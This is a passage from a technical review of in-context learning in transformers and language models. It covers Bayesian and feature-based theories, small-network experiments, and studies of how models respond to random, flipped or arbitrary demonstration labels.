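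| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM's result suggests that the ability comes largely from the structure of the data and does not depend on attention. The theory can't explain the difference between the two larger transformers because its predictions depend only on how well a model fits the pretraining distribution, and the two predict new documents equally well.

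In-context learning disappeared when all the training documents came from one concept. It also disappeared when the transitions in the training data were random, even though the random data contained every possible pair of successive tokens. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts. The theory predicts this failure, because a concept with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability no matter how many examples support it.

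Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An exact Bayesian predictor, unlike the tally, would also be sensitive to order here, because it treats the prompt as a single document in which each example continues the last.

### Features as concepts

Feature identification is a special case of this theory. Let each concept name one hidden feature and say that the label equals $h_j(x)$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the opposite with probability $\epsilon$. Let the inputs be equally likely under every concept. A demonstration that agrees with the feature then multiplies the concept's probability by $1-\epsilon$, and one that disagrees multiplies it by $\epsilon$. With a prior $\pi_j$ and the score $s_j$ from the tally, the posterior is

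$$p(j \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto \pi_j \left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right)^{s_j/2}$$

The demonstrations therefore affect the posterior only through the tally, and the rest comes from the prior. A reversed rule counts as a separate concept with score $-s_j$.

With 10% label noise, the factor for the score is $3^{s_j}$. For the six reviews, this factor is 729 for sentiment and 9 each for topic and the reversed punctuation rule. If the priors are equal, sentiment gets 97.6% of the posterior, and the probability of "foo" for the dessert review is 89%, just below the 90% maximum under this noise. Because the factor grows exponentially with the score, Bayesian inference is much closer to choosing a single feature than the soft vote is.

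Suppose that only two rules are possible, one in which positive reviews get "foo" and one in which long reviews do, and that the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the sentiment rule. If a long negative review is labeled "foo", that label has a probability of 0.9 under the length rule and 0.1 under the sentiment rule, so it divides the odds by 9. The table shows the effect of several such demonstrations and the resulting answer to a query on which the two rules disagree.

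| Demonstrations that fit length but not sentiment | Odds, sentiment to length | Probability that the answer follows length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 82% |
| 3 | 1 to 81 | 89% |

Demonstrations that fit both rules leave the prior odds of 9 to 1 unchanged, however many there are. The prior therefore decides between the rules for prompts like those of Si and colleagues, where the demonstrations cannot. Measured preferences for some features could serve as estimates of this prior.

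The assumed label noise matters as much as the prior. At 1% noise, a single conflicting demonstration moves the odds from 9:1 to 1:11, while at 30% it takes three to reverse the preference. So if a model switches to length after two conflicting demonstrations, we can't tell whether its prior was weak or its assumed noise was low. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, report that small trained transformers approximate such likelihood ratios when they have to choose between two hypotheses.

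### Evidence that does not come from the labels

The two accounts diverge when concepts also affect the inputs. Leaving aside the jumps between examples, the full posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_i p(x_i \mid \theta)\; p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

and feature identification uses only the last factor. Suppose one concept is the sentiment of restaurant reviews and another is the topic of news reports, and each review is ten times as likely under the first. Six reviews then favor sentiment by a million to one before the model considers any labels. Random pairings of the reviews with the words "positive" and "negative" would make the sentiment concept less probable, but those words are even less likely as news topics. Once the model has inferred the concept, it can label the query with the mapping it learned in pretraining.

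A post by the Stanford AI Lab distinguishes four sources of evidence in a prompt: the inputs, the set of possible labels, the format, and the pairing of inputs with labels. Random labels remove only the pairing, so Bayesian inference can still succeed when no feature agrees with the labels. This behavior defines task recognition. But when the labels are "foo" and "bar", the model can learn which word goes with which kind of review only from the pairing, so the two accounts again make similar predictions.

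Under Xie's condition, labels may provide less of the evidence than the input tokens do. If two features disagree on half of all inputs, a two-valued label with 10% noise provides on average 0.88 nats per example, far less than the 4.6 nats of the start term. The input tokens would have to supply the rest. Xie and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five long ones. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, so lengthening the prompt did not by itself improve accuracy. Ten different short examples gave 71.4%. These results fit the theory, but the differences are small and come from one dataset.

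There is also direct evidence against exact Bayesian inference in language models. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner must have the martingale property, meaning that its predictions stay the same on average if it samples new data from them and updates on those data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violate this property and that their uncertainty doesn't shrink as it should with more data. They conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. Their argument is convincing for a learner that treats the demonstrations as interchangeable. Xie's predictor treats them as continuous text, so it need not have the property exactly. A rougher approximation to Bayesian inference also remains possible, but it is much harder to refute.

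### Computing the weights in three layers

Bayes' rule specifies what a model should predict, but not how a network can compute that prediction. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that two additional transformer blocks can produce the Bayesian prediction if the activations already contain the posterior weights. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) construct a network that computes approximate weights itself.

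In this task, each new token depends on one of the $m$ tokens before it. A hidden random choice selects the token $g$ positions back with probability $\lambda_g$. A matrix $\pi^*$ then gives the probability of each possible new token given the selected one. This matrix is the same in every training sequence, so the network can store it in its weights. The mixture weights $\lambda$ vary between sequences, with every combination equally likely beforehand, so the network has to infer them from the prompt.

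The best predictor uses the posterior mean of $\lambda$, which has no simple formula. The construction replaces it with one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent for weights that must stay positive and sum to one. Starting from equal weights, the step gives

$$\hat\lambda_g \propto \exp\Big(\eta\, m \sum_t \gamma_t(g)\Big), \qquad \gamma_t(g) = \frac{\pi^*(y_{t-g},\, y_t)}{\sum_{h=1}^m \pi^*(y_{t-h},\, y_t)}$$

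where $\eta$ is the step size. The responsibility $\gamma_t(g)$ is the probability that the token $g$ places back produced $y_t$, if all positions were equally likely at first. Each of the three layers needs one attention head:

1. Every token attends to the $m$ tokens before it, with match scores $\log \pi^*(y_{t-g}, y_t)$. Softmax turns these scores into the responsibilities, and position vectors store each one in its own slot.
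2. The last token averages the responsibilities over the sequence.
3. The last token uses these averages, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, as match scores for the most recent $m$ tokens. The resulting attention weights are $\hat\lambda$, and the output matrix applies $\pi^*$ to the weighted tokens.

Suppose $m = 2$ and the current token had probability 0.6 given the token one place back and 0.2 given the token two places back. The responsibilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. With $\eta = 1/(m+1)$, one step raises the first weight from 0.5 to 0.583, which is also the exact posterior mean. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that the two always agree to first order when there is little evidence. After ten such observations, however, the step gives 0.966, while the exact posterior mean is 0.875.

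The step size therefore has to shrink as the sequence grows, which is why the second layer averages instead of adding. But with a fixed $\beta$, more text makes the averages more accurate without making the weights more concentrated, so the one-step estimate is less accurate than the Bayesian one on long sequences. A few more steps narrow the gap. Trained three-layer networks show attention patterns much like those in the construction.

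Positions here correspond to features in the tally, and the sum of responsibilities serves as the score. Abernethy's transformer could only test whether a label equals a coordinate, whereas this one can use any relation that $\pi^*$ contains. It still can't learn a new relation from the prompt, such as the one between "foo" and happy reviews. The proof also assumes an attention-only network with $\pi^*$ already encoded in its weights, and doesn't show that training finds these weights.

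### A concept as a list of feature weights

Tang, Peng and Huang (2025), in *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning*, make no assumption about how pretraining documents arise. They assume only that the language model provides $K$ features $f_k(x,y)$ of an input and a candidate label, and that the true label probabilities are

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^K \alpha_k f_k(x,y) + R(x,y)$$

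The concept is the list of weights $\alpha$, and $R$ is what the features don't capture. An extractor added to the frozen model estimates $\alpha$ from the demonstrations. It averages each feature over the demonstrations with their actual labels, then corrects for how the features vary together. With two labels and features of the form $h_k(x)\,y$, this is the least-squares solution $C^{-1}r$, up to a constant. The method uses no prior, so it is closer to regression than to Bayesian inference.

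If $R = 0$ and the demonstrations determine all $K$ weights, the average squared error of the estimated label probabilities is at most

$$\frac{K}{n}\,\rho\, a$$

The factor $\rho$ measures how poorly the demonstrations cover the query's features, and its minimum is 1. The factor $a$ measures label noise. It is zero when every input determines its label, and at most 0.18 when the most likely label always has 90% probability. Tang, Peng and Huang conclude that a few demonstrations are enough when labels are predictable and the features capture the task.

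That conclusion needs a further condition, because a few demonstrations rarely determine all the weights. With k labels, each demonstration adds at most k − 1 independent directions. With four labels, 4,096 features would therefore require at least 1,365 demonstrations, and five demonstrations can determine at most 16 directions. For shorter prompts, a second theorem adds an error term for the part of the concept that matters for the query but that the demonstrations don't reveal. This term can be large even without label noise, but it vanishes if the demonstrations cover all the query's features, so the choice of examples is crucial.

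With five random demonstrations, the extractor raised average accuracy across six models from 44.7% to 51.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but lowered it from 52.9% to 52.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test. Choosing demonstrations with a small $\rho$ raised the GPQA result to 55.5%. The models' features evidently contain usable information about these tasks. Because the extractor was added to the models, the results don't show that language models perform the same calculation on their own.

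### Known topics and new ones

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies a model without labels. The model has $D$ topics, each a list of probabilities for $V$ words, drawn at random and then fixed. Each document consists of $T$ words drawn independently from one topic. Each of two kinds of test document has its own optimal predictor.

The specialized predictor knows all $D$ topics. It computes the posterior probability of each from the words so far and averages their predictions, as in Xie's formula. The probability of a wrong topic falls exponentially, so the number of words it needs grows only as $\log D$. The in-context predictor is for a topic that never occurred in training, and it assigns word $a$ the probability

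$$\frac{\text{count of } a + 1}{t + V}$$

after $t$ words. If "soup" makes up three of the first eight words and the vocabulary has 32, the next word is "soup" with probability 4/40, or 10%. This predictor has to estimate every word's probability, so it needs a number of words of order $V$. Both predictors are Bayesian. The specialized one has a prior over $D$ known topics, while the other's prior covers every possible topic, so calling a model "Bayesian" doesn't settle whether it can handle a new task.

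The paper also works out how much training each predictor needs. For an ideal learner with $N$ training documents, the average excess loss over the specialized predictor is

$$\frac{D(V-1)}{2NT}$$

to leading order, provided the documents are long enough to identify the topics. Specialization therefore requires more training tokens than the $DV$ word probabilities in the topics. The in-context rule has a simpler form that does not depend on $D$, and a comparison of parameter counts suggests that a network can learn it from about $V^2/(2TG)$ documents, where $G$ is the reduction in loss that the rule offers over guessing uniformly.

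With 32 words, 512 topics and 128 words per document, $G$ is about 0.23 nats. The in-context rule should then appear after roughly 17 documents and specialization after roughly 128. With ten times as many topics, the in-context rule should still appear after roughly 17 documents, but specialization should take roughly 1,280. Cagnetta and Christensen prove the law for the ideal learner, but they do not prove that the parameter-count argument applies to a trained transformer. Small trained transformers do follow both scales.

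This may explain why the GINC networks failed on new concepts. With five concepts and 10 million tokens, their training was far into the range where networks should specialize, although GINC's documents are more complicated than lists of independent words. It is much harder to tell where a language model falls relative to this range, since web text has no obvious number of topics.

### Concepts built from parts

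A new task can also be a new combination of familiar operations. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, replace the fixed set of concepts with a grammar that builds documents by combining operations, such as finding a country's capital or repeating a pattern for several objects. A concept is then a tree of operations, and its description length is the number of nodes. Trees with fewer nodes have higher minimum probabilities, so the grammar's prior favors simple tasks.

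For an ideal predictor trained on unlimited text of this kind, they prove a bound on the total number of errors as the prompt grows from one example to $n$. The bound is proportional to the task's description length plus $R_n$, the extra length needed to describe $n$ repetitions. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the error rate goes to zero. The link between a task's prior and the number of errors is easiest to see when each concept determines every answer. Each wrong prediction then rules out concepts that held at least half of the remaining probability, so a correct concept with a prior probability of one in a thousand allows at most nine errors.

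A grammar like this gives some probability to combinations that never occurred in training. A model could then learn the rule "positive film or negative restaurant" from a prompt even without a ready-made feature for it, although it could make more errors than when learning sentiment alone, because the rule takes longer to describe.

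## Experiments on small networks trained from scratch

Experiments on small networks show what training produces, whereas proofs show what a transformer could compute and Bayesian theory gives the best prediction it could make. Researchers invent a family of tasks and train a small network only on prompts from that family. Because they know the variable that determines the labels in each prompt, they can look for it in the activations and compare the network's predictions with the best possible ones. They can also vary the training data and see when an ability appears. The attention maps of Abernethy and colleagues and the head-masking tests of Chen and colleagues came from such experiments.

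We can learn little from these networks about where a feature such as sentiment comes from, because their inputs are usually short lists of numbers or ready-made image embeddings. Shen and colleagues object to training and testing on the same narrow family of tasks, and their objection applies here too. A mechanism found in a small network is therefore only a candidate explanation of how a language model learns in context. A larger network may also succeed where a small one fails.

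### Forcing a network to infer the task variable

If good in-context learning requires inferring the latent concept, a network that has to infer it should do better, at least on queries unlike those in training. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* by making a small change to the transformer.

In an ordinary transformer, the query can attend to every demonstration, so the network could answer by comparing the query with the demonstrations, without inferring the rule. In the modified version, one transformer compresses the demonstrations into a short vector, the bottleneck. A second network receives only this vector and the query. Both versions had about the same number of parameters. Each prompt contained 16 to 128 demonstrations.

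The ordinary transformer was slightly more accurate than the other version on queries like those in training. The table shows the results outside the training distribution.

| Tasks | Task variable | Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on lines, sums of sine waves and random neural networks | Slope, amplitudes or network weights | Queries spread three times as widely | Both versions got much worse, the ordinary one slightly less so |
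| Classification with straight or curved boundaries | Weights that define the boundary | Queries spread three times as widely | Both did fairly well |
| Pattern puzzles, hidden rules for potions and stones, gene-knockout data | Pattern rule, potion rules or genes knocked out | New combinations of familiar parts | Both did fairly well |

The bottleneck gave no clear advantage on any of these tasks, even though a linear probe could recover the true task variable from it in most of them, and did so much better than a probe on the raw demonstrations. Training the bottleneck to predict the variable hardly improved the answers, but replacing the second network with the true formula did help. For linear regression, this meant converting the bottleneck into a slope and multiplying it by the query, which sharply reduced the error on distant queries. The original network had evidently encoded the slope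 but not learned a form of multiplication that worked beyond the training range. For regression on random neural networks, even the true formula did poorly, probably because the weights were too hard to infer from the demonstrations.

The network can find the relevant variable, which is the second step in the feature-identification account, and still fail at the third step of applying it to the query. The experiment is good evidence that correct inference is not enough for generalization. It also weakens the claim that explicit inference is necessary, since the ordinary transformers did just as well without a bottleneck.

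For the potion task, Mittal and colleagues searched the activations for a ten-dimensional subspace that they could overwrite to make the answers follow different rules. They found one in the bottleneck but not in the ordinary transformer. But the ordinary transformers may still have inferred the variable, with the information spread over many layers and positions.

The regression failures may also matter less for the six reviews, where applying a feature means checking whether a review is positive rather than multiplying unfamiliar numbers. The classification results are more relevant, but that test was fairly easy. Labels become more predictable far from the boundary, so widely spread queries were less ambiguous than those in training.

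### How close the predictions come to the best possible rule

Chaudhry and Gadkari trained two-layer transformers on tasks for which the optimal rule has an exact formula. Each prompt contained 32 labeled inputs, each a vector of 16 numbers drawn from one of two Gaussian distributions, and the network had to decide which distribution the query came from. The optimal rule uses the sign of the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the query's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under the other.

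In the first task, the distributions have their centers at $k+\mu$ and $k-\mu$, and both $k$ and $\mu$ change from prompt to prompt. The log-likelihood ratio is

$$2\mu^\top(x-k)$$

so the network has to subtract the shift $k$ and measure the result along the direction $\mu$. In the second task, both distributions have their center at zero but differ in spread, and the ratio depends only on the squared length of the input, $\|x\|^2$. No single coordinate correlates with the label, so a tally of raw coordinates would fail, but a tally that included the squared length would succeed.

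| | Shifted centers | Different spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the transformer | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy with the true parameters known | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Correlation of outputs with the true ratio | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation with the true ratio | not given | 0.98 |

When the classes differed in spread, the network ranked queries almost perfectly, though its outputs were not proportional to the ratio. Chaudhry and Gadkari interpret the larger gap in the first task as a sign that the network only approximates the rule. But the rule uses the exact values of $\mu$ and $k$, which can't be determined from 32 demonstrations. Estimating both from the class averages, which is close to the best one can do, would give an accuracy of about 79%, so the network was near the limit. The gap is smaller in the second task because each class provides about 256 numbers for estimating a single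 spread.

However, the rule didn't generalize fully. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the shifts were three times as large as in training, whereas the class-average method works equally well for any shift.

To test whether the network used a fixed similarity rule, the researchers compared it with a method that averages the labels, weighting each in proportion to $\exp(x_\star^\top x_i)$. The correlation between the two was only about 0.33. When they froze the parts of the attention heads that compare inputs at their random starting values, accuracy was at chance. Accuracy was also at chance when they shuffled the labels, so the network was not simply grouping similar inputs.

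These results rule out one fixed similarity rule but not similarity in general. With equally many examples of each class, coded as +1 and −1, the class-average method predicts the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top(x_\star-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input. This is itself a vote weighted by similarity, once the average has been subtracted from the query. As with the six reviews, the same calculation counts as copying labels or as weighting features.

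In the first task, heads in the first layer already pushed the output toward an answer, while in the second, information about the ratio became readable only at the final output. This fits the idea that the network must compute a nonlinear feature before it can use it, but the internal evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the activations to test the idea.

Training was also fragile. When the inputs and labels arrived as separate tokens, as they do in a language model, accuracy stayed at chance. With 20% of the demonstration labels flipped, accuracy was about 53%, whereas the class-average method would still get roughly 73%. A larger network might well overcome both problems.

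### What unlabeled inputs contribute

An unlabeled input adds nothing to the tally, because there is no label to multiply its features by. Fan, Rosu and colleagues (2026) state in *In Context Semi-Supervised Learning* that a single layer of linear attention also gains nothing from unlabeled inputs, and they cite *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) for the proof. The 2025 paper also shows that deeper or looped networks can benefit from unlabeled inputs.

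One way to use unlabeled examples is to guess their labels. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, prove that a multi-layer transformer can do this if it writes out intermediate steps. The transformer emulates expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and using those estimates to update the description of each class.

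Fan and colleagues instead use the unlabeled inputs to build better features. For example, if the inputs lie on a rolled-up sheet and the label depends on distance along the sheet, two points on neighboring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. Three labeled points are too few to show the sheet's shape, but a hundred points are enough, with or without labels.

Their construction has two stages:

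1. Attention measures how close each pair of inputs is, with weights proportional to $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/\sigma^2)$. Further layers use these weights to find coordinates that change slowly between neighboring points, by computing eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian.
2. The remaining layers fit the labels by gradient descent, using the new coordinates as features.

Fan and colleagues trained both stages together on sets of 100 points. On a difficult combination of five geometric shapes, the network reached 66% accuracy with three labels and 74% with forty. A version whose first stage made only one pass over the data reached 53% and 61%. The quality of the features therefore mattered more than the extra 37 labels. Because every set had 100 points, the experiments don't measure how much each additional unlabeled input helps.

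An ordinary transformer seemed to learn something similar. Given image features and three labels per hundred images, it did poorly until it had about 1,200 training datasets, then improved abruptly. Its internal representations of the two classes separated at the same point.

The tally assumes that the network first computes each feature $h_j(x)$ from one input at a time, but here the features depend on all the inputs in the prompt. The labels still determine how the features are used, but the inputs also provide information about the task. With fixed features, adding fifty unlabeled reviews to the six labeled ones would not change any score. If the extra reviews helped a language model label the dessert review, the tally alone could not explain it.

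### Storing tasks or learning them from the prompt

A network may also learn only to recognize the tasks it has seen, and not to solve new ones. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this with sequences from Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before it. They trained two-layer transformers on $K$ chains with ten states each, then tested the transformers on both those chains and new ones.

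The networks developed two main mechanisms. When they could handle new chains, they used an induction head that averages the states that followed every earlier occurrence of the current state, instead of copying a single state. This average estimates the transition probabilities directly from the prompt. The head can locate those occurrences because the first layer stores the previous state at each position.

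When the networks memorized the training chains, they used what the paper calls a task recognition head. Its first layer converts each pair of neighboring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$, and its second layer averages these into a task vector:

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$$

A final feed-forward network combines $\varphi_n$ with the current state to retrieve the stored transition probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues copied the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network's predictions followed the first chain. This is causal evidence for a compact task variable, which the network developed without an artificial bottleneck.

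Which mechanism appeared depended on the number of training chains:

- Below about 94 chains, the networks memorized them.
- Between about 94 and 7,000, they first learned to handle new chains but later switched to memorization if training continued long enough.
- Above about 7,000, an estimate based on extrapolation, they should never switch, because the network can no longer store and retrieve so many chains.

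The lower threshold depends on which mechanism forms first. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which made memorization easier, raised it about tenfold. Close to the threshold, the outcome also depended on the random starting weights. Among networks trained on the same 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and others did not form one during the experiment.

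However, a simplified network without an induction head learned to handle new chains using the same averaging mechanism, when it was trained on many chains and its task vector could hold about 100 numbers, enough for a full table of transition probabilities. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore wouldn't show whether the model had recognized an old task or learned a new one.

### When networks learn to select the right feature

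*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) uses an image task with a distractor feature, which Markov chains lack. The label is land bird or waterbird, and the distractor is the background, land or water. The background matched the label in 90% of the demonstrations but was unrelated to it in the test queries. The transformer had 80 million parameters, and its inputs were embeddings from a pretrained image model.

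In ordinary training, every prompt used the same rule, so the network stored it in its weights, and accuracy barely changed between 4 and 512 demonstrations. Harutyunyan and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the dimensions of the embeddings, with a new order for each training prompt that stayed the same throughout the prompt. The network could then no longer rely on fixed positions and had to use the demonstrations.

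Their second change was to insert a query after each demonstration during training. These queries came from a set in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common, so a network that relied on background would get half of them wrong. The queries gave away no information because other tokens could not attend to them.

The table gives the network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. In the harder version, the researchers added a strong background signal to every embedding.

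| Training method | Original, 4 examples | Original, 512 examples | Harder, 4 examples | Harder, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.0% | 84.8% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Shuffled dimensions | 70.9% | 92.6% | 10.9% | 77.5% |
| Balanced queries | 87.9% | 86.9% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Both changes | 68.4% | 92.0% | 61.9% | 90.2% |

Shuffling made the networks learn from the prompt. Balanced queries made little difference in the original version, probably because the embeddings represent birds much more clearly than backgrounds. They were essential in the harder version. Four demonstrations will often contain no conflict between bird and background, so the increase from 10.9% to 61.9% suggests that training had biased the network toward the bird before it counted any matches. With 512 examples, the network also outperformed a standard method that is given the background of every training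 image and reached 86.9%.

Shuffling was less effective on a text task about whether one sentence contradicts another. With both changes, accuracy was already 85.8% after two demonstrations and rose only to 87.7% after 512, so the weights may still have stored much of the rule.

The bird network could distinguish new pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy after 100 demonstrations, and swapping the two labels lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points. But when a network trained on the original version was tested on the harder one, it got every query right when the background matched the usual label and every query wrong when it didn't. It had apparently learned to ignore one form of background information, but not to identify distractors in general.

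The researchers then trained networks on many pairs of animal and plant categories, with a different distractor each time. They created each distractor by copying some embedding dimensions from one category into examples of the other. These networks learned from the prompt to some extent even without shuffling, because the rule now varied. The best version reached 99.1% on conflicting examples from new categories. It reached 92.2% on the original bird task with 256 demonstrations, but only 2.3% on the harder bird task.

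In these experiments, networks learned to select features from the prompt when the rule changed too often for them to store it, and when training queries penalized using distractors. Varied distractors helped the skill transfer to new tasks, but only within limits. The best network handled the added background signal until the signal reached about 40% of the average embedding length. Beyond that, the network increasingly followed the background.

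## Language models given random, flipped or unrelated labels

The bird networks learned to match features with labels because other strategies failed in training. A language model is trained on ordinary text, so it may not have learned to do this. Researchers can test whether it has by changing the labels in the demonstrations and keeping the inputs the same. If the model relies on agreement between features and labels, its answers should change.

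They have done this in three ways:

- Random labels keep the usual words, such as "positive" and "negative", but chance decides which review gets which. Any remaining accuracy must come from the rest of the prompt and from what the model already knows.
- Flipped labels swap the words consistently. The pairing is as informative as before, but it contradicts what the words mean.
- Unrelated labels replace the words with others, such as "foo" and "bar", whose meaning gives no hint of the answer.

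Scores on flipped labels are easy to misread because some researchers mark answers against the original labels and others against the flipped ones. A model that follows the demonstrations perfectly scores close to 0% under the first method and close to 100% under the second.

### Small losses from random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They used two methods to get answers from each model. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. With the direct method,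 using random English words instead of the real label words lowered performance by a further 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that the models took the inputs, the possible answers and the format from the demonstrations, and the mapping between inputs and labels from pretraining.

Some drops were larger than these averages. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Several of the models also did little better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose.

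A model that counts matches between features and labels could produce the same result if it had a strong prior. Suppose its only candidates are the usual rule and its reverse, with starting odds of 1,000 to 1 for the usual rule and an assumed label error rate of 30%. Each label that fits the usual rule then multiplies those odds by 7/3, and each label that doesn't divides them by 7/3. With 16 random labels, the reversed rule becomes more likely only if at most three labels happen to be correct, which occurs in about 1% of prompts, so accuracy would hardly change. But 16 flipped labels would leave odds of more than 700 to 1 for the reversed rule. Random labels therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores how inputs and labels are paired from one that uses the pairing but has a strong prior.

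Min and colleagues also tried labels that are always wrong, which are a better test. On classification, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in learning from demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit of having demonstrations. This is fairly strong evidence that these two older models made little use of the pairing of inputs with labels. The multiple-choice results are less informative because the options change from question to question, so wrong answers don't define a reversed rule.

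### Larger models and new label words

Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by comparing random labels with unrelated ones. They used 16 classification datasets and three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The unrelated labels were numbers, letters or symbols. They drew a new assignment of these labels to classes for every prompt, so that a model could not benefit from an existing association, such as one between "0" and negative reviews.

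With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts lengthened. Even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With unrelated labels, accuracy rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with the correct natural labels, even though the prompts with unrelated labels also left out any wording that described the task.

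Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested flipped labels on models with up to 540 billion parameters. They gave 16 examples per class, so a task with two classes had 32 examples, twice as many as Min and colleagues used. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 against the original labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If the model had reversed all its answers, its accuracy would have been 9.7%. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance, and smaller models mostly kept giving the usual answers.

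Size also helped with "foo" and "bar", but the amount depended on the task. Small models could often beat guessing on sentiment or on whether a sentence was subjective. On one entailment dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM were near chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter version did well. The feature-identification account predicts this pattern if small models represent sentiment clearly and entailment poorly. Shi and colleagues' theory likewise attributes the effect of size to the number of features a model covers. But entailment is a harder task under every explanation, so the pattern does little to distinguish between them.

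Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM with unrelated labels by 9.6 points, but none of the tuned PaLM models fell clearly below chance with flipped labels. The tuning apparently strengthened the link between label words and their meanings more than it strengthened learning from the prompt. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restores the ability to follow flipped labels, even though that training includes no flipped labels.

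### What accuracy can hide

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, examined the probabilities that Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters assigned to possible answers. A forward pass produces a prediction at every token, so one pass gave them the model's prediction for each demonstration's label based on the preceding demonstrations. This gave them a learning curve from no demonstrations to as many as the prompt could hold.

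When the movie reviews in the prompt had random labels instead of correct ones, the average log-probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to the right answer was 0.51 lower, which multiplies a typical probability by 0.6. A fall from 0.95 to 0.57, for example, does not change the model's answer or its accuracy. The drop was 0.42 for the 7-billion-parameter version, so the effect was not confined to large models. Wherever a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made its probabilities significantly worse.

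If these models relied only on task recognition, their probabilities would not depend on how inputs are paired with labels, so the results rule that explanation out. They don't prove that the models learned a mapping, since a model might treat random labels as a sign that answers are unreliable and become less confident.

In a second, more direct experiment, Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the paper's authors and labeled each with its writer. No pretraining text could have contained this task, yet all but one of the models did better than guessing. They may have relied on familiar features of style, such as message length or punctuation, but they had to learn from the prompt which author each feature belonged to.

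With flipped labels, the models gave the flipped answer more often than chance, but their confidence leveled off below what they reached with ordinary labels, even when demonstrations filled the prompt. An instruction announcing the flip helped only at first. The labels "A" and "B" were easier to learn than flipped words but harder than ordinary ones, regardless of which letter meant "positive". A prior that favors the natural mapping would produce this order of difficulty.

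In another of their tests, half the demonstrations used ordinary labels and half used flipped ones. The models tended to follow whichever mapping came later in the prompt. The tally does not explain this, because every feature's matches should roughly have canceled out.

### How the early results fit together

| Study | Largest model | Demonstrations | Labels | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 175 billion parameters, but most had 13 billion or fewer | 16 in the main tests | Usual words, random or always wrong | Accuracy, or F1 for classification |
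| Pan and colleagues | 175 billion | Up to 32 | Usual words at random; numbers, letters or symbols | Accuracy |
| Wei and colleagues | 540 billion | 16 per class in the flipping tests | Usual words, flipped; "foo" and "bar" | Accuracy |
| Kossen and colleagues | 70 billion | None up to a full prompt | Usual words, random or flipped; "A" and "B" | Accuracy, log-probability and entropy |

F1 is an accuracy measure for classes of unequal size, and entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

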